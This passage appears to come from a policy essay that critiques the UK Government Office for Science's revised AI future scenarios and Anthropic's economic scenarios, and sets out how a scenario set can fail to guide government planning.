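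The most informative change is the replacement of AI Disappoints with Slow Burn. In Whittaker's summary, AI Disappoints had AI capabilities improving only somewhat by 2030, with the big laboratories just moving beyond advanced generative AI and investors looking for something else. By 2026 this was no longer believable, even as the scenario with the least progress. The Government Office for Science notes that the length of software tasks AI could complete in about half of attempts had grown from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. In Slow Burn, AI beats experts in several fields. The new name fits better because few people in 2023 would have called such systems a disappointment.

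So the slowest scenario in the first set was too slow, and the office was right to raise the minimum. But Slow Burn still includes a market correction that disappoints investors, now set in 2028, and progress slows only after that year. If a revision in 2029 moved the slowdown to 2031, the scenario would begin to look like a prediction that keeps being postponed. Progress may well slow eventually, and a government should prepare for that. Printing the earlier dates beside the new one would let readers see how often it had moved.

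Augmented Growth is different, because the Government Office for Science does not say that good outcomes had become more likely. Balance is still a legitimate reason to add the scenario, since officials who see only bleak futures may overlook opportunities. But a reader who sees only that the new set is more optimistic could conclude that the evidence had become more encouraging.

The revision does not show whether the office now thinks rapid progress is more likely than it did in 2023, because estimating likelihoods was outside the report's scope. New evidence can therefore lead the office to change what happens in a scenario, but not to say how seriously readers should take it compared with the others. The office could keep this approach and still publish a short note each year on which scenarios recent events had made more or less plausible.

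### How a scenario set could fail

To find out whether a scenario set has failed, its users have to decide beforehand what failure would look like.

One way a set of scenarios can fail is that the outcome falls outside its range. In Take-Off, the fastest UK scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. If it does, all five UK scenarios will have proved too slow within about 18 months of publication. Even departments that had tested their plans against all five would have at least a year less to prepare than they had assumed.

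A set of scenarios can also fail because it leaves out the combination of conditions that occurs. The UK set would fail this way if AI in 2030 were very capable but little used.

Anthropic's economic scenarios cover such a wide range of growth, from 2.4 to 15.4 per cent a year, that actual growth is unlikely to fall outside it. Their account of who gains is easier to test. In all three, other workers' pay rises relative to knowledge workers' pay. If AI use spread as widely as in the substantial scenario but knowledge workers' relative pay rose instead, the model itself would have a flaw that switching to another scenario could not fix.

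For a department, the most important failure would be a plan that passed in every scenario and then failed for a reason none of them included. Officials can learn from this only if they record what each test found, what they changed as a result, and which problems they considered and dismissed. Then, when a plan fails, they can check whether the scenarios left out the problem or whether they saw it themselves and did nothing.
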